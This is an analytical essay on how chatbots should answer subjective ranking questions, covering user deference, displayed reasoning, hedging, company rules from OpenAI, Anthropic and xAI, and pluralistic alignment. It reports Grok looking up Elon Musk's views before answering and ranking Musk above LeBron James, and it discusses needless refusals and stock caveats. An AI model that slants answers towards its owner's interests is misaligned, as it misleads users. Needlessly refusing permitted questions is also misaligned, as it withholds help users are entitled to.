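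*IdeaTaste* (2026) provides some evidence of how much models pick up of a community's opinion. It had six models use the research literature up to 2025 to write more than 90,000 proposals in four fields, then compared these with the papers that researchers in those fields published in 2026. The proposals covered the tasks and methods that the researchers later worked on, but rarely matched their concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest behind on expected success. The AI proposals that resembled no human paper fared worst. If rankings work similarly, a chatbot should be fairly good at naming the players fans take seriously and less reliable about their exact order.

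Almost everyone who writes about football would include Messi, Pelé and Maradona among the candidates for greatest player, and a chatbot that left them all out would be a poor guide. Writers agree much less on which of them comes first, yet a headline like "AI names Messi the greatest" reports only the chatbot's choice for first place.

The value of a summary also depends on how independent the opinions in it are. Treat each published opinion as an imperfect reading of what football followers think, with an error variance of 1. If every pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* opinions has this variance:

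variance = *r* + (1 − *r*) / *n*

If each opinion has a variance of 1 and the opinions are uncorrelated, averaging 314 of them brings the variance down to about 0.003. With a correlation of 0.2, the variance never falls below 0.2 however many opinions you add, and the average of 314 is about as precise as the average of five independent ones. Sports sites copy each other's lists, and fans read the same sites, so a thousand pages that put Messi first may contain much less information than a thousand independent opinions. In the extreme case, Germain's, there was only one page.

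Asking several chatbots doesn't solve this, because they learned from much of the same text. Trehan and Chopra found that models often share preferences that differ from the authors'. If ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all name Messi, that is somewhat better evidence of the consensus than one answer, but weaker evidence than agreement among three independent critics.

Even if a model had perfect data on the distribution of opinion, it would misreport that distribution by giving a single name, because readers couldn't tell whether 60% of writers agreed or all of them did. If 60% of writers favoured Messi, an accurate answer would be "Most writers put Messi first, but a large minority prefer Pelé or Maradona." That is a claim about opinion, which readers could check against polls and published lists.

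A chatbot is therefore most trustworthy as a guide to consensus when many people have written about the subject independently, and when they are the people whose opinion the user wants. English-language writing about the greatest footballers probably comes close to meeting both conditions if the user wants the opinion of people who write about football in English. It would be a worse guide to opinion in Lagos or among people who never post online. The place rankings are worse still, because much of what ChatGPT has learned about a poor country comes from people who don't live there, and nobody should want to consult their consensus that its people are less beautiful.

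## Experiments on wording, displayed reasoning and taking sides

Readers who know that an answer comes from a chatbot still respond to how it is written. Asked who the best footballer is, a chatbot can name Messi in one sentence, name him after several paragraphs of visible "thinking", open with "I'm not sure, but", or ask what the user values before choosing. Labelling a text as AI-written adds little authority on average, so these differences may matter more than the label. The user's wording also matters, because a chatbot asked for a verdict will usually give one.

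### Asking for a verdict or for help in reaching one

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, studied how people put subjective personal questions to chatbots. Some users ask the chatbot to make a judgment for them, which the researchers call using it as an oracle. Others ask for information or options and make the judgment themselves. The typology covers four tasks, with examples adapted here from the paper:

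| Task | Asking for the judgment | Asking for help in judging |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding people | Does this text mean she is upset? | How else could I read this text? |
| Judging conduct | Was my manager unfair to criticise me? | What might make the criticism fair or unfair? |
| Choosing | What should my fitness goals be? | How could I go about setting fitness goals? |
| Writing | Write to her and say I can't come | Make my draft warmer |

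"Who was the greatest footballer?" resembles the question about the manager, and "What would put Pelé ahead of Messi?" resembles the question to the right of it. But Cheng and colleagues studied private matters such as jobs and relationships, so any conclusion about public rankings is an inference. Someone who wants a chatbot to decide whether she should resign may be looking for relief from a hard choice, and people rarely ask about footballers for that reason.

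In two public collections of chatbot conversations, more than 90% of the requests about understanding people or judging conduct asked for the judgment itself. For requests about choosing and writing, the share was 44% to 56%. If public questions follow the same pattern, very few people who ask a chatbot to evaluate something ask what the evaluation depends on.

The researchers used a language model to sort the messages. It agreed with human annotators on a little over 70% of a test sample, and the annotators agreed with each other about as often. Individual labels are therefore rough, but with a figure above 90%, many could be wrong without changing the overall conclusion.

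Cheng and colleagues collected 140,834 messages, sent between December 2022 and August 2026, from 52 people who donated their chat histories. Among the subjective personal requests, the share that were for a judgment rose fairly steadily, with a correlation of 0.80 with time. The donors increasingly asked chatbots to interpret situations and make decisions, and asked less often for a set of options.

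Requests for a judgment rose from 7.3% of all messages in the first three months to 13.0% in the last three. This trend is weaker and could be due to chance. The starting figure is also unreliable, because the first period contains only 82 messages from three people, so 7.3% is six messages. The last period contains 23,714 messages from all 52 donors. People who took up chatbots later may always have used them differently, and the models changed too. The donors were unusually heavy users, since the study required more than 50 past conversations.

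Before seeing an analysis of their messages, the donors ranked the ways they used AI. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common use; random guessing among the eight types would have produced six or seven. Asking the chatbot to decide was the most common use in the messages but came fourth in the donors' rankings. Asking it to lay out considerations came second in their rankings but second to last in the messages. The survey asked about the previous six months, while some histories went back years, which may explain part of the mismatch.

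Krügel and colleagues found that people also underestimated how much a chatbot's moral advice had swayed them. Together, the two studies suggest that people misjudge both how often they ask for verdicts and how much those verdicts affect them. Many donors were also uneasy about what they learned. Of those asked, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, and 25 thought the amount was about right.

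### Talking to an AI or a supposed human

Cheng and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 520 people discussed a decision they were unsure about, such as whether to accept a job offer. Participants believed they were talking either to an AI or to another participant, but the partner was always a language model, which imitated a person when participants expected one. Requests for a judgment made up 20.0% of the messages people sent to the "AI" and 11.1% of those they sent to the "human".

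The first messages complicate this seemingly strong evidence that people treat AI as an authority. People wrote them before the partner had replied, so only their beliefs about the partner could have affected what they wrote. At that stage, 29.7% of the messages to the "AI" and 26.4% of those to the "human" asked for a judgment, a gap that could easily be chance. Most of the difference therefore appeared after the partner had begun to answer. A model writing as an assistant probably sounds more like an adviser than one playing a stranger from an online study, which may have led people to ask it for more advice.

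Believing that the partner was an AI also had no detectable effect on how far people changed their minds. The average changes in the two groups were 1.06 and 1.03 on the researchers' scale. This fits the label experiments, in which presenting a text as an AI's rarely made it more persuasive. People who asked for at least one judgment changed their minds more than those who asked for none (1.16 against 0.89), but they may have been more undecided to begin with.

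Before the conversation, participants had described AI with a metaphor. Those who chose warmer metaphors were more likely to ask the AI for a judgment, with 55% higher odds for each standard deviation of warmth. The machine heuristic would predict that people want judgments from something cold and impartial. This result is only a correlation, but it suggests that they also want them from something they think of as friendly.

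### Chatbots that take a side

For evidence on the chatbot's behaviour, Cheng and colleagues used an earlier three-week study in which 1,015 people sent 95,405 messages. Researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that affirmed the user's views, one that challenged them, or a balanced one that did neither. Requests for a judgment made up 5.4% of messages to the affirming chatbot, 5.5% of those to the challenging one and 4.4% of those to the balanced one.

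The difference is only about one message in a hundred, but that is nearly a quarter more requests than the balanced chatbot received. Flattery can't be the whole explanation, because the chatbot that contradicted people had the same effect. Both chatbots that took a side also answered with judgments more often, so people may have learned from the replies what sort of question to ask.

In this study, taking a side meant supporting or opposing the user. A chatbot that names Messi takes a side about football, and the person asking may have no opinion on the question. It is therefore only a plausible guess that verdicts on public questions also encourage people to ask for more.

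Cheng and colleagues then tried to make models less like oracles. They added a sentence to each prompt describing what the user wanted. Models gave fewer ready-made judgments when told that the user wanted to work the matter out alone, and more when told that the user wanted a fast answer. When models had to infer the goal themselves, three large commercial models inferred that the user wanted a fast answer between 49% and 58% of the time, while four small open models did so at most 8% of the time. Asking models to reason about the user's long-term goals in general terms did not change their answers.

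The researchers also retrained the four small models on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer in each pair more probable. This worked about as well as the added sentence. They then had 198 people compare the original answers with the retrained models' less directive ones. People preferred the less directive answer 46% of the time, and 53% of the time when they imagined wanting to develop their own interpretation.

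Both results are close to an even split, so people's immediate preference for a verdict seems to be mild, at least when small models write the answers. An automatic scoring system gave the lowest marks to the models that had become least directive. Developers who train models on scores like these would push them towards giving verdicts, even if users barely prefer verdicts. These tests measured the style of the answers and how much people liked them, so they can't show whether less directive answers make people defer less.

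### Displayed reasoning

Many chatbots show some of the text that a model generates before its answer, often under a heading such as "Thinking". For a question about ranking footballers, this text might compare Messi's goals with Pelé's World Cups. Lack and colleagues argue that such displays make a model appear to reason, and so make it seem like something people could defer to. On their account, people defer when they also believe that the machine knows more or judges better than they do. Most people accept that others can reason, for example, but wouldn't let just anyone calculate a drug dosage.

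They argue this part of their case but ran no experiment to test it, and they state that displayed reasoning does not necessarily increase deference. Even so, they want to discourage asking models to give users reasons for their answers. They have better support for the narrower point that the displayed reasoning may not describe how the model reached its answer. Users often see only a summary, which a smaller model may have written.

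*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested the effect of showing an AI's reasoning. The 752 participants predicted whether each of 40 job candidates would be hired, first alone and then after seeing an AI's recommendation. A formula generated the correct answers from ratings of education, experience and personality fit, weighted 1, 1.2 and 1.5. The AI never had the personality ratings. Participants received them for the last 20 candidates, and the researchers told them that the AI lacked this information.

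| Reasoning shown | Agreement with AI, same information | Agreement with AI, participant knew more | Gain in accuracy from knowing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| One line of reasoning | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Three lines of reasoning | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

When only the participants, and not the AI, had the most important of the three ratings, seeing the AI's reasoning raised their agreement with it by about four percentage points and reduced the benefit they got from the extra rating. They still overruled the AI much more often than before, so the reasoning made them use their own knowledge less but didn't stop them from using it.

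A user who asks a chatbot a ranking question knows how much she cares about peak or longevity, which the chatbot usually doesn't know. Displayed reasoning might lead her to neglect her own priorities in a similar way. This is a guess, because the hiring task had correct answers and she is only expressing a preference.

A display of thinking can affect people even if it contains no reasons. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and a difficult feeling. Some saw a "thinking" panel for five seconds before the chatbot's suggestion, with a statement that the chatbot aimed to offer expert, evidence-based guidance. The researchers generated the suggestions with the same instructions for everyone. People who saw this panel gave the chatbot 71.6 out of 100 for understanding and trust, and people who saw no panel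 gave it 61.7.

The score is less relevant to deference than it sounds, because only one of its four items is about trust. The other three concern whether the chatbot understood the user's goals, needs and intentions. Ratings of the chatbot's competence did not clearly differ. The panel also came with a pause, which may itself have suggested care. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by showing a "thinking" message to the participants who saw no reasoning.

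*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that people's trust in flawed reasoning depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, and that people who trusted it more noticed fewer errors. This may limit how well readers can protect themselves by checking the reasoning. A Messi supporter, for example, may find a weak case for Messi sound. The reasoning then makes him more confident in an opinion he already had, which is different from deferring to the chatbot.

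In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers from a chatbot. People relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Sources could also help with rankings by showing whose opinion the chatbot is repeating.

### Length and expressed doubt

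Wording that expresses doubt usually makes people rely on an answer less. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which openings such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on an AI's incorrect answers.

How often people rely on an answer depends heavily on its opening phrase. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". All the percentages the paper lists are multiples of four, as they would be with 25 responses per phrase. Small differences between phrases therefore mean little, but the gap between doubt and certainty is far too large for the sample size to matter.

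*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 301 people estimated the chance that a model's answers to factual questions were correct. One set of experiments varied the length of the explanation and whether it began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Doubtful wording lowered people's confidence in the answers. Longer explanations raised it but did not help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

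Steyvers and colleagues measured that ability as the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and the phrase about certainty, a difference that could be due to chance. Long explanations therefore made answers more credible without helping people tell which were correct.

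Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that three lines of reasoning had about the same effect on agreement as one. Their shorter version already contained a complete argument, whereas the shortest answers in the study by Steyvers and colleagues contained none. Perhaps some reasons are much more convincing than none, and further reasons add less. But this doesn't fully reconcile the two results, because Steyvers and colleagues also found that long explanations did better than short ones.

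Most of this research concerns facts, but Wu and colleagues tested opinions too. Their 304 participants rated their belief in 12 factual claims and 12 contentious opinions from a Reddit debating forum on a scale from 0 to 100. They then read an AI's response to each and adjusted their rating. Some responses contained hedges such as "I'm not sure", some expressed certainty with words such as "undoubtedly", and others did neither. The researchers also varied the amount of evidence.

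On average, people moved 15.4 points towards the AI on factual claims and 10.9 on opinions. The AI's factual answers were always correct, which gave people a good reason to move. Half of its comments on opinions opposed the participant's view, yet the share of opinions on which people sided with the AI rose from 50.0% to 65.2%. People will evidently change their minds about a contested opinion after reading a short comment by an AI, although the experiment did not compare the AI with a human author.

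Confident wording worked less well than plain wording:

| Tone of the AI's response | Average movement towards the AI |
|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 points |
| Plain | 15.6 points |
| Emphatic | 13.2 points |

The hedges reduced movement by about a third compared with plain wording. Emphatic language did not increase it, and made people no more likely to switch sides than hedged language did. Responses with more facts and sources were more persuasive. The most influential answer about Messi may therefore be a calm, detailed paragraph, the kind chatbots already tend to produce. Wu and colleagues noticed that the model they used left out words such as "might" and "possibly" unless they asked for them. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a similar finding by Ulmer and colleagues, that models tend to favour helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty.

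Having any answer available may also make people less willing to withhold judgment. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice almost eliminated that willingness and nearly doubled people's confidence. The effect remained in a study of 310 people where the researchers had prepared only incorrect AI answers. In another experiment, some participants won 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for an incorrect one and got nothing for declining to answer, so answering made money on average only when the chance of being right was above 50%. The payments didn't restore people's willingness to decline.

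Saying "I don't know" to a ranking question is often sensible, especially for someone who hasn't thought about the criteria. If the result carries over, a chatbot's verdict could give people who had no view a fairly confident one.

### Doubt and matters of opinion

"I'm not sure, but Messi was the greatest" is an odd caveat because it implies that there is a correct answer and that the chatbot might have got it wrong. "That depends on what you value" implies instead that people with different values can reach different answers. In the example of the three players, a chatbot could have every score exactly right and still have no grounds for choosing among A, B and C.

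A ranking can involve both factual uncertainty and a choice of values. Suppose nobody knows A's peak score exactly, and it could be anywhere from 8.5 to 9.5. C's total is always 7.5. If A's peak score is *p* and the weight on peak is *w*, A overtakes C when:

5 + (*p* − 5)*w* > 7.5, or *w* > 2.5 / (*p* − 5)

The crossover is at about 0.71 if *p* is 8.5, and about 0.56 if *p* is 9.5. For someone who puts the weight at 0.6, the winner depends on A's true score, so better evidence would help. Someone who puts it at 0.4 will choose B and someone who puts it at 0.8 will choose A, whatever the evidence shows about A, so a hedge about A's score would not explain their disagreement.

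The usual remedy for overconfident chatbots, matching their wording to their internal confidence, doesn't solve this problem. Steyvers and colleagues showed that people are better at judging a model's answers when it writes, for example, "I am not sure" about an answer to which it gives a low probability. With this method, the invented model that names Messi 60% of the time might write "I am somewhat sure that Messi is the greatest". But that would present how often the model gives an answer as if it were evidence about footballers.

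The two kinds of caveat could also lead readers to do different things. Wu and colleagues cite research in which expressions of uncertainty made people more likely to check the information themselves. Checking helps when a chatbot might have the wrong number of goals. But when the question is who was the greatest, a reader who thinks the chatbot was merely unsure may look for a more confident source, which she will easily find. A statement that the answer depends on the criteria gives her a reason to stop looking and decide which criteria matter to her.

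It isn't obvious which caveat would reduce deference more. Expressing doubt suggests that the chatbot may lack knowledge, whereas calling something a matter of opinion doesn't question its competence. A reader might think that such a careful source deserves to be followed, or she might decide that no source has authority over her taste and ignore the chatbot's choice. In support of the first possibility, Wu and colleagues also cite a study in which appropriately expressed uncertainty increased users' trust.

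No published experiment seems to separate the effect of a chatbot expressing doubt from the effect of it saying that a question is a matter of opinion. The experiment by Wu and colleagues comes closest, because it applied hedges to opinions as well as facts. One hedge, "I cannot provide a definitive answer", could even mean that no definitive answer exists. But the researchers never told readers that a question was a matter of opinion, and they reported the effect of tone for facts and opinions together, so the hedges might have worked mainly on the factual claims.

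A researcher could test the effect of caveats by giving everyone the same chatbot paragraph in favour of Messi and varying one sentence. One group would see no caveat, and the others would read that the chatbot is unsure, that the question is a matter of opinion, or that the answer depends on how peak performance is weighed against longevity. The researcher could measure how far people move towards Messi, record whether they consult another source, and ask them to write a post about the answer. The posts would show which caveats people repeat when they pass on what the AI said.

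## Company rules and design options for ranking questions

Companies can't wait for that experiment, because people ask their chatbots ranking questions every day. They control the answers mainly through behaviour guides and system prompts. A behaviour guide describes how a company wants its models to act, and the company uses it in training. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the software adds before each user's question. Retraining a model takes a long time, but a company can edit a system prompt in minutes. Most rules about opinions in these documents concern politics and morals, and only a few also cover sport or art.

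### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI introduced the newest version of its behaviour guide, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The company organised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). When a user asks a ranking question, human agency is a reason to help her decide, but faithfulness to her intent is a reason to give her the name she asked for.

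*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, adds that users and developers can explicitly request a viewpoint, but a model shouldn't adopt one just because it guesses they would like it.

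How this applies to "Who is the greatest footballer?" is unclear. The user wants a name, which could count as asking the model to take a side, but she hasn't asked for a particular point of view, as she would by writing "Argue that it's Pelé". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

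He also quotes a somewhat helpful passage. The model may raise points that the user might care about on reflection, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. A chatbot could therefore mention that the choice of criteria matters, but it shouldn't withhold a name because it thinks a wiser user wouldn't want one.

Mowshowitz considers OpenAI's new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so older examples are still a reasonable guide. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) said the model should rely on the best evidence for factual questions. On personal preferences, such as a liking for anchovy ice cream, it should chat casually and respect the user's taste. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the considerations without taking a stance, but it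 should plainly condemn slavery and genocide.

Who the greatest footballer is depends partly on fact and partly on taste, and the rule on taste does not discourage a chatbot from answering "Messi, easily". The rules are stricter for political comparisons. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether the model prefers the current or the former president, and the approved reply is that it has no political beliefs and tries not to pick sides.

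OpenAI's test for political bias follows the same line. According to the news report *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, the test checks whether a model acts as if it had personal political opinions, among other behaviours, but the company never defined "bias". A model could pass the test and still name a greatest footballer every time someone asked.

The 2025 Spec also covers users who press the model to pick a side. The model should remind them that its response doesn't necessarily reflect its developer's view. In the example, the user claims that he will be punished unless the model chooses, and in the approved reply the model flips an imaginary coin that lands on "YES". The coin flip honestly shows that the model has no reasons for its choice, but a screenshot of the last word alone would look like a verdict. The reminder protects OpenAI from having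 the opinion attributed to it, but doesn't explain the criteria to readers.

Two less prominent rules in that version would help more. One says that on subjective questions, the model can state its interpretation and assumptions and give a thoughtful rationale. The other says that when a question is ambiguous, the model should often guess what the user means and state the guess. For a question about popular colleges in Rochester, the approved answer begins with "Top colleges in Rochester, New York", and offers to cover another Rochester if the user meant a different one. "Greatest" is similarly ambiguous. A chatbot could assume that it refers to all-round attacking play, name a player on that basis, and let the user correct the assumption.

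OpenAI also lets developers who build products on its models change the default. In another example, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model answers "No" when a user asks whether it believes in the policy. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. If she posts the reply as "AI says", she may unknowingly pass on a position the developer chose.

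According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company clarified in August 2026 how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Such a rule could matter for requests like the one to remove "the fake gods" from a picture. But all these rules describe what OpenAI wants, and the company admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic calls its guide for Claude a constitution. The January 2026 version is the final authority on how the company wants Claude to behave, although Anthropic warns that Claude may not always behave that way. The company uses it at several stages of training and says Claude also uses it to construct training data. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's emphasis on rules.

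Under the constitution, Claude should by default give balanced information on contested political questions and not volunteer its own opinions. It can decline openly, for example by saying "I'd rather not share a view on that", but it should avoid being deliberately vague, such as by writing three paragraphs that only pretend to answer. This reticence is meant for hot-button issues, so it gives Claude little reason to refuse a question about footballers.

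*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes giving a model pairs of requests from opposing political sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it, and comparing the quality of the two responses. Anthropic also checked whether the model acknowledged opposing arguments and whether it refused. Most of the company's work on political even-handedness does not test which option a model picks.

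A researcher could adapt this to sport by asking a model for the best case for Messi and the best case for Ronaldo, then checking whether the two arguments are equally careful. A model might do well on that test and still name Messi every time someone asks who is better, because the test doesn't measure its default answer.

### xAI's prompts for Grok

xAI put its best-known rules on contested questions in Grok's system prompt, which it changed several times in July 2025. Early that month, the company told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", as Fortune (2025) reported. For footballers, this would be odd advice, because most published rankings are subjective viewpoints from the media. Without them, Grok would have match statistics but little evidence of how people weigh one achievement against another.

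The AI news site The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that Grok's answers changed within days. On 8 July, Grok answered that there are "potentially infinite" genders. By 11 July, when xAI instructed it to act more independently, its answers called that idea "subjective fluff". Four days later, xAI restored an earlier prompt. The business version, which didn't have these edits, gave much more neutral answers to the same political questions. Anyone who quoted Grok that week was quoting a product whose instructions might have changed since the previous day.

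Users also noticed that Grok 4 searched for Elon Musk's views before answering some political and social questions, but not when asked for the best type of mango, according to The Decoder. xAI, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), explained that when a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion and, because xAI had made it, looked up what the company or Musk had said. Users who asked for Grok's opinion in those cases could therefore get the views of xAI or Musk.

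xAI responded by adding an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis". This did not prevent the episode four months later in which Grok ranked Musk above LeBron James for fitness. That question was about sport, so safeguards written only for political topics would not have covered it either. A company's own interests can affect any ranking that includes its owner, its products or its rivals.

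Versions of the Grok 4 prompt that xAI published in 2025 also addressed subjective political questions. If a user demanded a partisan answer or a particular format, Grok was allowed to ignore the demand and look for a non-partisan, truth-seeking answer. The rule guards against instructions such as "answer with one name only", which can make a disputed question look settled. But it applies only to politics, so a user could still force a one-name answer about footballers or guitarists.

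Outsiders can't be sure that xAI's published system prompts include all the rules Grok follows. In July 2025, xAI blamed some of Grok's antisemitic posts on a line in its system prompt, but Willison found that the line did not appear in the history of the published prompts. In 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts for its chat products, which suggests that he no longer considered xAI's published prompts an adequate record.

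### Five answers to one question

A company could tell its chatbot to handle ranking questions in at least five ways: decline, give a pick with a general disclaimer, name the criterion and then the pick, show how the order changes with the criteria, or report how people are split on the question. The table has a short sample of each. The last column assumes somebody who wants a verdict picks one sentence from the answer to post. The poll figures are invented.

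| Approach | Sample answer | What one quoted sentence leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | "I don't choose a greatest footballer, but I can compare any players you like." | The refusal |
| Pick and disclaimer | "Lionel Messi is the greatest. This is only one view, and many fans disagree." | "Lionel Messi is the greatest." |
| Criterion, then pick | "On all-round attacking play over a long career, Messi is the greatest." | The criterion and the pick |
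| Changing order | "Messi comes first on all-round attacking play, Pelé on World Cup wins, and Maradona on how far he carried his teams." | Three criteria and three picks |
| Division of opinion | "In a poll of 2,000 fans, 48% chose Messi, 27% Pelé and 14% Maradona." | The split, with fans as the source |

The general disclaimer is the easiest to drop when people quote the answer, because it is in a separate sentence. Putting it in the same sentence as the answer would make people more likely to quote both, but "Messi is the greatest, though this is only one view" still leaves out what could change the answer.

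A refusal to rank keeps its meaning when quoted, but it can also become a news story. A headline such as "AI refuses to name the greatest footballer" might suggest that the question is forbidden or that the company is timid. The refusal also doesn't help the user unless she accepts the model's offer to compare players.

Someone who wants a verdict can get around any of these formats by quoting only part of a sentence. "Messi comes first" is an accurate quote from the answer that shows how the ranking changes with the criterion. Putting the criterion before the name makes this slightly harder, because a preview that cuts off the end of the sentence keeps the criterion and loses the pick. An editor can still reverse the two, but that changes the claim.

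An answer can name its criterion and still be absurd, as Grok's "output under chaos" argument for Musk's fitness was. But people could see the definition of fitness behind that answer and make fun of it, which would have been harder if the answer had been just "Musk".

The stated criterion may not be how the model chose the name, since a model's displayed reasoning can differ from the process behind its answer. But "Messi is first on all-round attacking play" is a claim about Messi, so people can assess it with match records and footage however the model produced it. If the model says only "Messi is the greatest", people don't know what evidence to look for.

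Showing how the ranking changes with the weights gives most users an answer they can apply to their own priorities. In the three-player example, the lead passes from B to C at a peak weight of 0.5 and from C to A at 0.625. Suppose a million people ask, and the weights they would choose are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Then B is the right answer for 500,000 of them, A for 375,000 and C for 125,000. A chatbot could serve all of them by stating the two thresholds in one sentence, while always naming B would give half of them an answer they would reject if they worked it through.

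Few real questions have neat scores and a single weight, so a chatbot would usually have to choose two or three criteria and describe them in ordinary words, and it might leave out an important one. Pelé's supporters might object that citing only his World Cup wins makes his case sound weaker than it is. A longer list would avoid this objection, but it would be tiresome, and fewer people would read or quote it.

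### Polls have criteria too

When a chatbot reports how opinion divides instead of giving its own view, which looks like the most neutral choice, someone still has to decide whose opinion to count. When FIFA, football's world governing body, chose a player of the century in 2000, Maradona won the internet vote with about 54%, and Pelé got about 19%. Among a jury and readers of FIFA's magazine, Pelé won with about 73%, and Maradona got 6%. FIFA gave awards to both. A chatbot could truthfully report either vote alone, and its choice would affect which player readers thought most people preferred.

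The result also depends on whether a poll asks people for one favourite or has them compare the options two at a time. Among the million people with evenly spread weights, only 12.5% would put C first, so C would come last in a poll of favourites. But in head-to-head polls, 62.5% would prefer C to A, and C would tie with B.

The format can still be useful despite these problems. The short phrase "In FIFA's internet vote" names the voters, and a reader can check the result. The harder problem is that chatbots often have no suitable poll to cite. A model that instead estimates opinion from its training text should describe the result as an estimate and probably leave out percentages.

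### Why ranking questions may deserve special treatment

An answer that gives only a name leaves out the criteria behind it and is the easiest kind to quote. A long essay on Pelé would at least show which achievements counted most.

Scale is another reason. Football critics disagree, so a fan who reads several of them learns that the question is open. If 60% of critics favored Messi, a chatbot that always gave its most likely answer could name him in every reply, and the agreement between replies might look like evidence that the question was settled.

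Anthropic writes in Claude's constitution that Claude talks with people on a massive scale, and that because copies of a model have the same weights, their choices are highly correlated and their mistakes compound. A popular model with eccentric taste could therefore mislead millions of people in the same direction, whereas a newspaper critic with such taste misleads only some readers, since others read different critics.

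Ranking footballers does little harm, because fans have strong views of their own and not much depends on the answer. Rankings of hospitals, charities, neighbourhoods or political leaders could do more, because people may act on them and most users know less about the options. A rule limited to politics would not cover several of these.

### Why it may be a mistake

Users who ask a chatbot for a pick usually want one. Someone choosing a film for the evening doesn't need an explanation of how critics disagree about cinema, and may reasonably resent getting one. People who want criteria can ask for them. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people divided almost evenly between more and less directive answers, so a chatbot that always refused to choose would annoy many of them.

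Evasive answers can also mislead. Player D, for example, doesn't rank first under any weighting, so a chatbot that answered "it all depends on your values" when asked whether D was the greatest would imply a controversy that doesn't exist. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI warned against false neutrality on questions with no valid opposing view, and gave "Should tall people be allowed to play sports?" as an example that should get a plain yes.

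Another weakness of stock disclaimers is that readers can't tell a close contest from an obvious one if a chatbot adds "this is subjective" to every ranking. The same caveat would follow "Is A better than B?" and "Is A better than D?", even though only the first answer depends on the weights. Because the caveat never changes, people also have little reason to read it.

Companies also have a commercial reason to drop caveats. In March 2026, OpenAI updated one of ChatGPT's models to reduce unnecessary caveats and dead ends, which it described as a direct response to user feedback. In the same note, OpenAI promised less "overly declarative phrasing", so users had apparently also complained about excessive certainty. A February update had aimed to put the most important information first more reliably. Depending on what a company considers important, that could move the criterion for a ranking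 to the start of the answer or to the end.

These objections are strong against refusals and stock disclaimers, but much weaker against naming the criterion. "On all-round attacking play, Messi" gives the user the pick she asked for, adds only four words and is specific to her question. It doesn't imply that every player has an equal claim. The main drawback is that it sounds less conversational, since a friend in a pub would just say "Messi".

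A sensible default would be for the chatbot to name its pick and the main criterion behind it, and, when the result is close, the criterion on which the runner-up does best. When one option clearly wins on every reasonable measure, the chatbot should name it without a caveat. On political and moral questions, it is better to report how opinion is divided, because even a carefully explained pick from a company's model could look like an attempt to influence people.

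Requests for "one name only" are harder to handle. On sport and art, a chatbot should probably comply, because the user has made her wishes clear and can see the question she asked. People who see the answer later can't work out the question from a name alone, so whoever publishes the answer has to include the question.

### Pluralistic alignment

Researchers call the broader problem of building models for people who disagree "pluralistic alignment." *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three ways a model could serve people with different values and perspectives.

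An Overton pluralistic model gives the range of reasonable answers in one response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of positions that people consider acceptable in public debate. A steerably pluralistic model can answer from any perspective or set of values the user specifies. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as people in a chosen population would give it.

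The answer that shows how the order changes with the weighting is close to Overton pluralism. It has to leave some answers out. In the three-player example, one defensible rule is to drop any player who loses under every weighting, which removes D but keeps A, B and C. The rule works only after people have agreed on the measures and scores, and in politics they are often arguing about those.

If the user supplies the criterion, the model's pick is a case of steerability. "Who is the greatest if I care mostly about World Cups?" is closer to a factual question, and the user can try another criterion if she dislikes the answer. If the model chooses the criterion itself, its answer only states the perspective the model took.

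Distributional pluralism has a weakness on ranking questions. If a chatbot names players at random, in proportion to their support, its answers as a whole match the population's views, but each user still sees only one name and can post it under the words "AI says". Only someone who collects many answers can see how opinion is divided. A chatbot that reports the split in every answer shows this to each user.

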